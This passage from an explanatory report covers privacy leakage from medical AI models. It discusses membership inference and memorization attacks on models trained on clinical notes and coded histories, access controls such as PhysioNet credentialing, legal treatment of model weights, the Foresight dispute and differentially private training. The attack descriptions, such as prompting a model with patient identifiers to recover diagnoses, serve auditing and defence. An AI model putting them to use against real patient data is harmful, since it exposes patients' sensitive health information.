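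The AUROCs cover only the generated notes that mentioned the condition, which were 76 of 200 for abortion and 62 of 200 for HIV. For most patients, the attacker would have learned nothing. But when the model attributed an abortion to a patient, it was right 98% of the time, and when it attributed HIV, it was always right. Those rates are high partly because 84% of the patients in the abortion subset and 79% in the HIV subset had the condition. Even so, an attacker who asks about one person and gets a clear answer has good reason to believe it.

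The amount of copied text is a less reliable guide to harm. With the appointment details, 36% of the copied tokens were template text, such as a standard line that the patient has no chest pain. Of all copied passages, 45% appeared in more than one patient's notes, and 4.9% appeared in the notes of more than 8,000 patients. A hospital that counted every match would therefore overestimate the leak.

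The study may also overstate the leakage a more cautious developer would see. The model's error on new notes was lowest after the first pass through the data and rose after each of the next two, and the researchers attacked the model after the third. They did not test de-identified notes or a model further trained as a chatbot. Ronaghi and colleagues say their results show that such leakage can happen, but they do not estimate how common it is.

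### Coded histories

Researchers have found much less leakage from models trained on coded histories. Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025), in *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, ran six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on the de-identified hospital histories in MIMIC-IV. In one test, they gave the model part of a patient's history, without any codes directly related to a sensitive diagnosis, and measured how often it generated that diagnosis.

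When the prompt gave only basic facts such as age, the AUROC was 0.55 for infectious diseases, 0.62 for substance abuse and 0.60 for mental illness. When the prompt included the first 50 codes of the patient's history, it rose to 0.74, 0.75 and 0.72. But a longer history helps any good model predict, whether or not it has memorized the patient. In one case, the model predicted HIV after a very low count of a type of white blood cell, and a doctor might well have suspected HIV too.

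Other predictions were harder to explain. When a prompt described a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls and left soon afterwards, the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations. Tonekaboni and colleagues proposed checking such cases by changing the age in the prompt. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably memorized one person. In the two cases they describe in detail, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests the model had learned general patterns. They also tried membership inference on 10,000 samples and found no statistically significant difference between patients in the training data and those outside it.

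Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) separated memorization from medical inference more cleanly in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*. They added a random marker, A or B, to the end of each of 228,508 MIMIC-IV histories and trained a model with 49.5 million parameters on the marked histories. Medical knowledge can't predict a random marker, so a model can recover it only by memorizing the patient's history.

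For patients outside training, the AUROC was 0.50, as expected. For training patients it reached 0.549, so the model had memorized something, but very little about any individual. At the point in training when the model worked best on new patients, it gave a probability above 75% to the right marker for one patient and to the wrong marker for one other.

Stibbe and colleagues also tested a model trained without markers. They prompted it with just enough of each patient's history to be unique in the training set, then checked whether it generated a depression diagnosis. It did so in 16.4% of continuations for training patients with depression and 16.8% for similar patients outside the training set. They found no reliable disclosure about individual patients.

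### Patients hidden by the average

The average risk across thousands of patients can be low even when a few of them are badly exposed, so Knolle and colleagues measured each patient's risk separately. They trained 200 models on each of seven clinical datasets, including X-rays, skin photographs, mammograms, heart tracings and emergency department records. Each model used a random half of the patients, so about 100 models had trained on any given record and about 100 had not, which was enough to calculate the record's AUROC. They gave each patient the score of their most exposed record, since an attacker who recognizes one record knows that the patient was in the training data.

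The attack did little better than guessing over a whole dataset, but in every dataset it succeeded almost every time on a small group of patients.

Larger models exposed more patients. On 16,523 skin photographs, no patient had an AUROC of 0.95 or higher with the smallest model, which had about 1.5 million parameters. For progressively larger models, the share of patients at or above that threshold was 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 1,000, then 1 in 10. The photographs had no patient identifiers, so the researchers counted each as a separate patient. The last two models had the same design but took images of different sizes, so the number of parameters alone cannot explain the final jump.

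The skin model that exposed patients the most was also the best at diagnosis, so a developer would have had to give up accuracy to protect patients. On chest X-rays, the largest models exposed more patients than smaller ones and were also worse at diagnosis, so there was no such trade-off.

The risk also differed between groups. Knolle and colleagues looked at the most exposed 1% of records in each dataset. Among the emergency department records, patients with Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, appeared in that 1% more than twice as often as expected from their share of the dataset. Black patients appeared 31% more often than expected, and cancer patients 18% more often.

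In the mammogram dataset, images with findings suspicious for cancer were almost 13 times as common among the most exposed records as in the dataset overall. The researchers had trained the models only to judge breast density, without tumour labels. Across the datasets, most of the groups overrepresented among the most exposed records made up less than a fifth of the records, though the relationship between group size and exposure was only weak to moderate.

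Memorization depends on how much an image stands out visually as well as on how rare it is. *Rare, Distinctive, Memorized*, by Parampottupadam, Sav and colleagues, compared fine-tuned medical image models that had trained on a given image with otherwise identical models that had not. The rarest class of image was not the most memorized. In a dataset with equal numbers of each class, making images grayscale raised their memorization score from 0.004 to 0.480. A hospital therefore can't find its most exposed patients just by looking for its smallest groups.

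An attacker can exploit this with far fewer than 200 models. Knolle and colleagues attacked two openly available chest X-ray models with a single borrowed reference model and no graphics processor, reaching AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The patients in the training data came from different hospitals than those outside it, so the attack may partly have detected which hospital an X-ray came from. An attacker may also need only part of a patient's record. For some emergency patients, the AUROC stayed high when the attacker knew only age, sex, complaints and vital signs.

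Training the model across several hospitals without pooling their records does not help, because the attack is on the finished model. Differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can influence the weights, lowered the risk in Knolle and colleagues' experiments.

### Why the results differ

These studies all differ from one another in more than one way, so it's hard to say how much each difference contributes to leakage. Identifiers probably matter a great deal. In the family-practice notes, the name, date of birth, visit date and clinician came just before the medical details, so the model could learn to continue from the identifiers to the details. Names were rare in MIMIC-III, and the MIMIC-IV histories contain none. De-identification should therefore remove the easiest way to prompt a model for a patient's details, though an unusual medical history might still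 work as a prompt.

Coded records also contain less for a model to memorize than clinical notes do. Stibbe and colleagues' model used a vocabulary of 4,509 codes, with test results grouped into ten bands and exact dates replaced by intervals. Many patients share stretches of a history coded this way, whereas a clinician's notes on one patient may contain sentences that appear nowhere else.

The size of the model relative to its data supports the same conclusion. Ronaghi and colleagues' model had about 9 parameters per token of patient data, and Stibbe and colleagues' had about 0.17. When Stibbe and colleagues trained a model on only 1,000 patients, with about 39 parameters per token, it recovered the random markers almost perfectly. These ratios are only a rough guide, because the larger model had already learned from other text.

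Patients in the family-practice data had an average of 14 notes each. Of the copied passages that revealed medical details and belonged to a single patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes. In Knolle and colleagues' early experiments, splitting one patient's similar records between the training and comparison groups made the attack look weaker than it was.

Repeated passes through the data can increase memorization too. Li and colleagues found that the published version of one medical model copied text in 18.2% of tests on its fine-tuning data. When they repeated the fine-tuning, the figure was 3.0%, and they suspect that the original developers trained for too long. But the number of passes doesn't explain all the differences between models. Judging by its stated batch size and number of steps, Stibbe and colleagues' full model went through its data several hundred times,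 yet it memorized far less than Ronaghi and colleagues' model, which went through its data three times.

### What a failed attack cannot rule out

When one attack fails, a better one may still succeed. As *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* notes, researchers showed in 2022 that the standard membership inference attack of the time had substantially underestimated leakage. Knolle and colleagues' attacker sees only the model's predictions, but someone who downloads the weights can inspect them directly, which makes stronger attacks possible.

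Averages can also hide exposed patients. Tonekaboni and colleagues found no significant difference in membership scores, but some patients could still have been exposed. Small samples can miss them too. If an auditor checks 300 patients and finds none exposed, the true share could still be about 1%, which would be more than 2,000 people in a training set the size of Stibbe and colleagues'.

Some tests also limit how much a model can reveal. Stibbe and colleagues' depression test used deliberately short prompts and stopped each continuation after 1,000 tokens. For about a third of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appeared after the thousandth token of their history, so many continuations would not have reached it.

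Stibbe and colleagues' marker test recovered the markers almost perfectly from the model trained on 1,000 patients, so it can detect strong memorization. This result does not show that the test would detect a few exposed patients among hundreds of thousands. The markers must also be in the records before training, so a hospital can't use the test on a model it has already built.

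## Access-controlled release of data and weights

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe, so many holders limit who receives their records and weights. They either vet each recipient or keep the material on their own computers.

### Credentialed access at PhysioNet

PhysioNet, a repository that researchers at MIT launched in 1999, distributes MIMIC and many other medical databases. Anyone can download most of them, but MIMIC users must first pass an identity check, according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*. Applicants describe themselves and their research, and staff decide whether they have a legitimate interest in the data. Staff may also email a referee, and the application is on hold until the referee answers. Lyrasis, a non-profit that supports libraries and research organisations, puts the usual number of applications at about 350 a week.

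Applicants also take a free online course on research with human data and submit the completion report as proof. They then sign the data use agreement, in which they promise not to "attempt to identify any individual or institution", not to share access with anyone, and to use the data only for lawful scientific research. Anyone who finds a detail that might identify a patient must email its location to PhysioNet, which helps catch what the de-identification software missed. Users who publish their results openly must publish their code too. Either side can end the agreement, but the user's obligations continue.

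Under PhysioNet's rules, a professor with access may not give the files to a student, because each member of a team or class has to apply separately. Researchers may not print a MIMIC note or X-ray as an example in a paper without the patient's explicit consent. But PhysioNet can do little to enforce these rules once the files are on a user's computer.

Online AI services have made the ban on sharing harder to apply, because a researcher who pastes a note into a chatbot sends it to another company. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT*, first posted in 2023, suggested cloud services such as Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review of the data switched off. *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents* describes a project that worked this way, using GPT models on Azure and Claude models on Amazon's Bedrock.

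PhysioNet's current policy, *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025), does not endorse any online service. Researchers may use one with MIMIC data only if they can verify that it does not store the data, train on it or let employees read it. PhysioNet warns that even a service that promises to retain nothing may keep copies in its logs or caches, and it strongly recommends running models locally.

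### Models trained on MIMIC

Lehman and Johnson (2023) applied the same access terms to model weights in *Clinical-T5*. They released four versions of T5, a text-to-text language model, trained on the notes in MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV. Although the hospital had already de-identified the notes, only credentialed users who sign the agreement can download the weights.

Lehman and Johnson restricted access to the Clinical-T5 models because of earlier research on GPT-2, a text-generating model. The version with 1.5 billion parameters had memorized sensitive information, a version with about 350 million had leaked some, and the smallest, with about 110 million, had leaked very little. The Clinical-T5 models have 220 million or 770 million parameters, which is within this range, and, unlike BERT, they can generate text. Lehman and Johnson report no attack on their own models, so the restriction is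 a precaution.

None of the agreement's ten clauses mentions models, but under PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), anyone who derives a dataset or model from MIMIC should treat it as containing sensitive information and share it only on PhysioNet, under the agreement that covers the source data. The developers of the simulated-patient system did this with the question sets they had built from MIMIC notes.

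Other developers have posted MIMIC-trained models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, where anyone can download them. The *ClinicalBERT* page describes a version of BERT trained on all the MIMIC-III notes, about 880 million words. The site counted 1.57 million downloads of the model in one month of early 2025, many of them probably by automated programs. The *Bio_ClinicalBERT* page lists the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell them. Another model, which Nazyrova trained on MIMIC-IV notes, had 42 downloads in a month.

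Both postings depart from the 2024 guidelines, but the popular one accompanied a 2019 paper, before the rule existed. The practical risk is probably small, since the notes were de-identified and attacks on BERT have recovered little. Still, the case shows that a restriction can quickly become ineffective. If PhysioNet asked Hugging Face to remove the model, copies would remain on thousands of computers.

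Conditions also get lost as people build on each other's work. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 124,278 chains from a dataset to a model to an application on Hugging Face and GitHub, and found that 96.5% of the datasets and 95.8% of the models lacked the required licence text. These were general AI projects under permissive licences, which require little more than including a copy of the licence. If developers neglect that, they are unlikely to pass on a ten-clause agreement unless the website enforces it.

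On one gated Hugging Face page, visitors enter their PhysioNet username, and those with the required credentials receive access within minutes. This could let developers release a model on a familiar site without opening it to everyone.

### Checking a model before it leaves a secure environment

A secure research environment avoids scattered copies by keeping the records in one place. In Britain it is usually called a trusted research environment or safe haven. Staff approve the researchers and the project, and the researchers analyse de-identified records on a locked-down system. An output checker inspects each result before researchers can take it away.

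Checking a table is fairly easy. If a row shows that three patients at a small clinic had a rare disease, the checker can see the three and ask the researcher to merge the row with another. A trained model gives the checker only a file of numbers. Mansouri-Benssassi, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *Disclosure control of machine learning models from trusted research environments (TRE)*, explain what such a file can contain besides the weights:

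- the settings that the researcher chose, sometimes including the names of variables in the dataset
- the state of the training program when it stopped, which lets someone resume training
- for some kinds of model, actual training records

Researchers can release patient records by accident when they export a support vector machine, a long-established method for sorting cases into two groups. The model makes predictions by comparing a new patient with the training patients closest to the dividing line, so the saved model includes those patients' data. The researcher may not know this, and a checker who doesn't know the method won't look for records. Simple models can therefore be riskier to release than large neural networks.

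A dishonest researcher could also conceal thousands of records among a model's millions of weights. Rules for checking outputs are designed for small files, such as tables and charts, which can hide much less.

Members of the same group had interviewed staff at 14 British and six foreign environments and found that none had a mature process for checking models. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues proposed several remedies, including banning the riskiest types of model, inspecting the training code and holding back some records so that checkers could run their own tests.

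The last of these is simple to carry out. Suppose an environment gives a researcher 9,000 of its 10,000 records and keeps the other 1,000. The trained model is right for 99% of the 9,000 patients and 80% of the 1,000. It has overfitted badly, and an attacker could probably tell who was in the training data, so the checker refuses the export. If the figures were 82% and 80%, the checker would have less reason to worry, although a few unusual patients might still be exposed.

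The study came out of a British project called GRAIMatter, which also published recommendations for environments that receive requests to export models. A follow-on project, SACRO, produced free software to help check these models. One part warns researchers during training if they choose settings known to cause leaks. Another part runs membership inference and similar attacks on the finished model inside the environment and writes a report for the checker.

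These tools suit the small predictive models that health researchers most often build. But when a single model takes weeks to train on a whole country's records, a checker can't train 200 of them to measure each patient's risk, as Knolle and colleagues did. The environment's staff then have to rely on weaker tests, or keep the model inside and let approved users query it there.

### When weights count as personal data

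Whether an environment may release a model also depends on the legal status of the model's weights. Mansouri-Benssassi and colleagues describe three possibilities under the GDPR. The model may contain only anonymous data, in which case the GDPR does not apply. It may contain pseudonymised personal data, which whoever runs the model must protect accordingly. Or the risk may be high enough to require a contract stating who takes over responsibility for the patients' data. Without such a contract, it may be unclear who is responsible for a leak that occurs years after the release.

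In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejected the view that a model is always anonymous because it contains only numbers. For a model to count as anonymous, its developer must show an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training subjects' personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, even by accident. The assessment must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use.

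The Board gave no numerical threshold for "insignificant". Regulators decide case by case, using evidence such as how the developer selected and cleaned the data and how well the model resisted attacks, so the studies of leakage are legally important. A hospital could hardly call its model anonymous if the model copies passages of notes when prompted with an appointment reminder. A model trained on coded histories that resists every test has a much better claim, though a regulator might ask whether a low average risk hides a few patients at higher risk.

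Under the opinion, a model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than one that anyone can download, since fewer people could attack it. A hospital might therefore satisfy a regulator with a model whose access is restricted, but not with the same weights posted openly.

The opinion also affects organisations that receive models. If a developer trained a model unlawfully and it still contains personal data, another organisation that deploys it should check how the developer obtained the data. If the model is anonymous, the earlier breach does not normally make its later use unlawful.

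Under the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025, researchers and companies in the EU will be able to apply to national bodies from March 2029 for permits to use health records for purposes that include training AI. They will have to work in secure environments and may download only non-personal data. Any team that wants to take its model out of the secure environment will therefore need to show that the weights are anonymous.

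The law may become more lenient towards recipients. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a rule to the GDPR similar to the Court of Justice's rule on coded data. By the same reasoning, weights could be personal data for the hospital that trained the model and anonymous for a clinic that only runs it.

HIPAA applies to identifiable health information held by hospitals, insurers and their contractors, and it contains no rule on model weights. It does not restrict notes de-identified under Safe Harbor, so it probably does not restrict a model trained on them. A model trained on identifiable notes could disclose information that HIPAA protects, because a user might extract a patient's name and diagnosis. A hospital could try Expert Determination for such a model, but HHS wrote its guidance on that method for datasets.

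A newer American rule does deal with models. The Justice Department's Data Security Program, in force since April 2025, restricts transfers of Americans' health data in bulk, even if de-identified, to China, Russia and four other countries, and to people and companies connected with them. One of its examples is a chatbot that can reproduce the health records in its training data. A company that licenses the chatbot to a buyer in one of these countries breaks the rule if it knows, or should know, that the buyer could use it to obtain the records.

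### The dispute over Foresight

Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight on the coded records of about 57 million people, almost everyone in England, to predict the next event in a patient's history. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the records contain more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, such as admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations, from November 2018 to December 2023. The developers hoped the model would be especially useful for minorities and people with rare diseases, who are few in smaller datasets.

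The privacy controls on Foresight were about as strict as they could be without abandoning the project. The researchers trained the model on de-identified records inside NHS England's secure environment, and neither the records nor the model may leave it. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing but cannot see either. Even so, NHS England's director of data access, Michael Chapman, told reporters that it is very hard to be certain nobody could be recognised in such rich data, according to ZME Science.

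Family doctors had supplied patient records for COVID-19 research, and a joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners objected that nobody had told it the records were being used to train an AI model. The doctors are legally responsible for their patients' records, and in RCGP (2025) the College's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said they needed to be sure that nobody was using the data "beyond its scope". The committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's privacy regulator, as Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* also reported.

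NHS England paused work on Foresight and had its data protection officer review it, as Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reported on 4 June. In July the campaign group medConfidential (2025) complained to the Information Commissioner, objecting among other things that the project's backers had publicised the model and praised open science without publishing a paper. In September the regulator released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025).

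In July 2026, more than a year after the pause, NHS England's page still described the project as paused. Nobody had edited the page since July 2025, so this is only weak evidence that work had not resumed.

NHS England can reasonably say in its defence that the project went through an approval process that included members of the public, and that its stated purpose was to predict health outcomes after the pandemic. But the same page lists uses "beyond COVID-19-related research" among the team's future aims. A doctor who agreed to share records during an emergency could fairly ask how far those uses will extend.

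A secure environment controls who sees the records, but it doesn't ensure that the original permission covers a new use. If the regulator decided that the permission did not cover training Foresight, NHS England would probably have to retrain the model without the family doctors' records.

### What other hospitals gain from shared weights

Controlled release is worth the inconvenience only if the weights are useful to the people who receive them. The best evidence for models of coded histories comes from Guo and colleagues (2024), who tested the Stanford model at SickKids and at the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC data. They compared it with gradient boosting machines on eight prediction tasks. Gradient boosting is a standard method that combines many small decision trees, and each hospital could train such a model on its own data.

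Without further pretraining, the Stanford model matched locally trained models that had used all the available labels, and it did 13% better than them when labels were scarce. After Guo and colleagues continued its pretraining on local records, it needed fewer than 1% of the labelled examples to match a locally trained model that had used all of them.

They also pretrained models from scratch at each hospital. Starting from Stanford's weights instead was 60% to 90% more sample-efficient, so a hospital with fairly few records could reach a level of performance that would otherwise require far more patients. This is striking for a children's hospital, since Stanford's patients are mostly adults.

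The models trained on all the labels did as well as the unmodified Stanford model, so a large hospital with plenty of labelled outcomes may gain little from using it. SickKids and the Boston hospital are both academic centres, and smaller hospitals may record care less completely or lack staff to run the model.

Some newer work tests shared weights more strictly by allowing no local training. Shmatko and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained a model called Delphi-2M on about 400,000 UK Biobank participants to predict the onset of more than 1,000 diseases. They then ran it unchanged on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark, where its predictions were somewhat less accurate but still useful. The Danish records did not have to leave the country because the researchers could bring the model to them.

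The terms of credentialed access may prevent hospitals from using these gains in patient care. PhysioNet's agreement allows scientific research and "no other" purpose. Read literally, it lets a hospital study Clinical-T5 but not build it into the software its doctors use.

### What agreements can and cannot prevent

An agreement ties each copy to a named person who could lose their job or damage their career by breaking it. This probably deters most deliberate misuse, but it does much less to prevent carelessness or to stop a recipient who sees a chance to profit from the data.

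UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to data on 500,000 volunteers. In March 2026, *The Guardian* reported that researchers had repeatedly exposed participants' data online, often by uploading it by mistake with their analysis code. In April, the British government told Parliament that sellers had advertised UK Biobank data on Alibaba's shopping sites in China. The advertised data did not include names and had come from approved research institutions, whose access UK Biobank then withdrew.

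Withdrawing access prevents future downloads but can't recover copies already downloaded, and records without names are still vulnerable to linkage attacks. Weights are at least as easy to pass on as records, since a model trained on data from millions of patients may fit in a single file. A recipient who fine-tunes the model and posts it under a new name may leave little trace of its origin.

Controls also keep out people who would do no harm. In July 2025, PhysioNet announced that the Justice Department's rule had forced it to block certain datasets for users in China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela (*Latest News*, 2026). The block applies to anyone who connects from these places or has an affiliation there, whatever their research. PhysioNet told them it was "not a judgment on your work". People from more than 180 countries have registered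 on the site, according to MIT HST, the joint Harvard and MIT health sciences programme.

Elsewhere, delay is the main obstacle. PhysioNet usually approves applications in one or two weeks, but in June 2026 it warned of significant delays after staffing changes in its research group. It asks applicants to use an institutional email address and name a referee who will reply promptly. These requirements are easier to meet for a doctoral student at a large university than for a doctor at a rural clinic or a programmer working alone. A hospital that wants to share its model with such people without having to trust each of them must reduce what the weights can reveal about patients.

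## Differentially private training and why it needs a public start

Differential privacy limits what a trained model can reveal about any one record. A proof about the training procedure guarantees this limit, so it holds for anyone who downloads the weights and any attack they use, including attacks no auditor has tried. To meet the limit, a developer adds random noise during training, which makes the model less accurate. Models that start from publicly pretrained weights usually lose much less accuracy than models trained from scratch.

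### What epsilon limits

Suppose a hospital could train a model twice, once on all its records and once with a single record left out. Private training involves chance, so either run could produce many different models. The guarantee is that any given result is almost as likely with the record as without it. Formally, a training procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

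Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) sets how far the two likelihoods may differ. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for cases where the epsilon limit fails.

In the pure form of the definition, δ is zero, and epsilon directly limits what an attacker can learn. The blog Ted is writing things explains this limit in terms of betting odds. Seeing the model can multiply an attacker's initial odds that a patient's record was in the training data by at most e^ε. An attacker who starts at even odds can therefore reach a certainty of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε). At epsilon 1, that is 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.

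| Epsilon | Highest certainty from a 50% start | Highest certainty from a 1% start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 9 | 99.99% | 98.8% |

At epsilon 9, the proof guarantees almost no protection. Yet researchers often train at epsilon 8, and Cummings, Desfontaines and colleagues (2024) say in *Advancing Differential Privacy* that many large deployments ended up with settings that give little if any meaningful privacy. Real attacks usually succeed far less than the proof allows, partly because the usual proof assumes an attacker who sees every step of training, while someone who downloads a model sees only the final weights. But a hospital that relies on this gap is trusting that nobody will find a better attack.

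Delta has to be very small. A procedure that published each patient's record with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and otherwise ignored the data, would satisfy the definition with epsilon 0 and a delta of 1 in 100,000. In a dataset of 100,000 patients, it would expose one patient on average. Developers therefore aim for a delta well below one divided by the number of records.

Even a strict guarantee doesn't hide general patterns, which an insurer could apply to people whose records were never in the training data.

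### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

Ordinary training works by gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how to change each weight to reduce the model's error on some records. The usual private method, differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), changes how the program uses them:

1. The program draws a random batch of records, giving each record the same small chance of selection.
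2. It computes a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
3. It clips each gradient. If the gradient's length exceeds a limit C, the program shrinks it to length C.
4. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise, in proportion to C, to every number in the sum.
5. It divides by the batch size and updates the weights.
6. It adds the privacy spent on this step to a running total, and stops when the total reaches the budget.

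Nobody can know in advance how large a gradient an unusual patient will produce, so clipping sets a maximum length for every gradient. The developer can then calculate how much noise will hide any single gradient.

In an invented example, a model has two weights and the limit C is 1. One patient's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the program shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). Another patient's is (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5 and is left unchanged. The sum is (0.9, 0.4). If the noise happens to be (−0.7, 1.1), the result is (0.2, 1.5), which is mostly noise. With 1,000 patients whose gradients broadly agree, the sum might have a length of several hundred and noise of the same size would hardly matter, so private training needs large batches.

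The simplest way to track total privacy loss is to add up the epsilons, so ten steps at epsilon 0.1 have a total epsilon of at most 1. Developers use software that calculates a much tighter total. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2025) warn in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that switching to a tighter calculation can make a method look better even though the training is identical, so researchers should state which calculation they used.

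The privacy guarantee holds whatever anyone does to the finished model, as long as they don't go back to the records. A hospital can post the weights for others to copy or fine-tune without using more of the privacy budget, which makes the method attractive for open release.

Private training also takes longer. Graphics processors are fast because they average the gradients of a whole batch at once, but DP-SGD has to clip each gradient before averaging. Cummings and colleagues note that careful programming can avoid much of this slowdown, but this takes expertise that many hospitals lack.

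### Records and patients

Under this definition, the guarantee covers one record, but a patient may have many. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this narrow guarantee *event-level privacy* in its glossary, where the two datasets differ by a single event or row. Cummings and colleagues point out that researchers often assume each person contributes one data point, which is frequently untrue.

Removing a patient with three records means removing one record three times. Each removal can change the likelihoods by a factor of e^ε, so together they can change them by e^(3ε). A guarantee of epsilon 1 per record is therefore only epsilon 3 for this patient, and epsilon 9 for a patient with nine records. By the earlier table, the attacker's possible certainty rises from 73% to 95% and then to 99.99%. Delta grows even faster. At epsilon 1 per record, delta for a patient with nine records can be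 about 4,700 times the stated value.

Medical datasets often contain several records per patient. The family-practice patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' study had 14 notes each on average. CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays from Stanford, has 224,316 images of 64,540 patients, about 3.5 per patient. Mokhtari and colleagues define their privacy guarantee for one entry in the dataset, which for CheXpert appears to mean one X-ray.

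The remedy is to define neighbouring datasets as differing by all of one patient's data. *P3SGD* (2019) describes this for pathology, where each patient supplies many small images of tissue. A developer can then sample patients instead of images and clip each patient's combined gradient. *Amplified Patch-Level Differential Privacy for Free via Random Cropping* (2026) notes that record-level guarantees are finer-grained and tighter when each user contributes exactly one record. In that case, record-level and patient-level privacy are equivalent.

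Protecting all of a patient's records together lowers accuracy, because a patient with nine X-rays can influence an update no more than a patient with one. A hospital comparing two private models should check whether each epsilon covers a patient or a single record, since epsilon 4 per patient can be a stronger guarantee than epsilon 1 per note.

### Why noise hurts a model trained from scratch

*Why Is Public Pretraining Necessary for Private Model Training?* (Ganesh, Haghifam and colleagues, 2023) collects older results from a task in which a model turns tables of facts into sentences. The results are scored with BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches human-written answers on a scale of 0 to 100. The publicly pretrained starting point was GPT-2.

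| | No privacy | Epsilon 8 | Loss from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public start | 69.46 | 63.19 | 6.27 |
| No public start | 65.73 | 24.25 | 41.48 |

Pretraining added less than 4 points without privacy and almost 39 points at epsilon 8. Useful general knowledge should help both kinds of training by a similar amount, so Ganesh and colleagues looked for a separate reason why private training needs public data.

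Part of the reason is the number of weights. In the simplest case, estimating the average of p numbers from n records, the unavoidable error without privacy is roughly 1/n. Privacy adds roughly p/(ε²n²). With a million numbers, 10,000 records and epsilon 1, the added error is about 100 times the error without privacy. With a million records, the two are about equal. Privacy therefore adds the most error when a hospital's dataset is small. Protecting whole patients instead of single images also adds error, because n becomes the number of patients. For CheXpert, n falls from 224,316 images to 64,540 patients, which by the same rough formula makes the added error about 12 times as large.

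Ganesh and colleagues' main explanation is that training has two phases. They compare the possible weight settings to a landscape in which height is error. Training first has to find a good valley, then move down to its lowest point. Near a random start the ground is almost flat, so the gradient points only weakly towards the right valley, and noise can easily push the model into a worse one. Inside a valley the slope is clearer and noise does less damage. Training on public data can therefore bring the model into a good valley, even if that data differs from the private data, and training on the private records can then move it towards the lowest point.

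One test of this used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of everyday things such as cats and aeroplanes. The model trained with little or no privacy noise for a fixed number of passes, either at the beginning or at the end of training. Putting these passes at the beginning worked best in every setting. With speech recordings, a model pretrained on public data and then fine-tuned privately ended in the same valley as a model trained entirely on public data, while a model trained privately from scratch ended in a different one.

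A small amount of public data can help if it resembles the private data. On CIFAR-10 at epsilon 2, a model trained privately from scratch classified 64.9% of test images correctly. Treating 4% of the training images as public and pretraining on them raised accuracy by 7.1 percentage points. A hospital could do the same by asking a few patients for permission to train on their records without added noise, although patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

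### Objections to the public start

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, object that people can still have privacy claims over data on the web. They describe an invented company that fine-tunes GPT-2 on its customers' private messages with a very strict privacy guarantee. A man types his own name, and the model completes his phone number, because he once posted it in a technical document. The man is real, and GPT-2 does produce his number. The guarantee covered only the fine-tuning data, so it did not protect his number.

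Public training data can include information that people never chose to publish. GPT-2's training data included a long log of private conversations that the participants probably did not know anyone had recorded. Tramèr and colleagues worry that if developers describe models pretrained on such data as "privacy-preserving", people will stop trusting differential privacy where it does cover all the data, as in a census.

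A hospital can partly address this problem by stating exactly whose records the guarantee covers. Starting from weights that are already online also adds little to web authors' exposure, although Tramèr and colleagues argue that each new application spreads the information further. The problem is more serious when the "public" model was itself pretrained on clinical data, such as MIMIC notes.

They also object to the evidence. Researchers had often pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, and then treated CIFAR-10 as the private data. But every CIFAR-10 category also appears in ImageNet, so the model could recognise a cat before it saw any private images. In one widely used combination, researchers pretrained on a Google collection that outsiders can't obtain and treated the downloadable ImageNet as private.

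The web may contain nothing comparable to patient records. Tramèr and colleagues cite a large model trained on web images that correctly classified 59.6% of images in a test of lymph node tissue, where guessing would score about 50%. The model had not been fine-tuned on medical images, so the result reflects what it learned from web images alone, not how well it would do after private training. The critique is strongest as a call for better tests, because success on everyday photographs can't settle whether pretraining on public data helps with X-rays.

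They also warn that the best results came from very large models, which most people can't run themselves. A clinic might have to send its patients' data to a cloud company to use a model trained to protect other patients' privacy. This problem has become less pressing because small models have improved. The model in the clinical test described below needs only 4.4 GB of memory.

### Pretraining a language model entirely under differential privacy

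The most direct reply to the objection about web data is to protect the pretraining data too. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google researchers trained with differential privacy from random weights, using 13 trillion tokens of mostly English text. At its release, it was the largest open-weight model trained this way.

The privacy guarantee is epsilon 2 with a delta of about 1 in 10 billion. Each of the 100,000 training updates used about 518,000 passages to keep the noise small relative to the signal, and training ran on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. No hospital has enough text to train like this without using far more of its privacy budget on each step.

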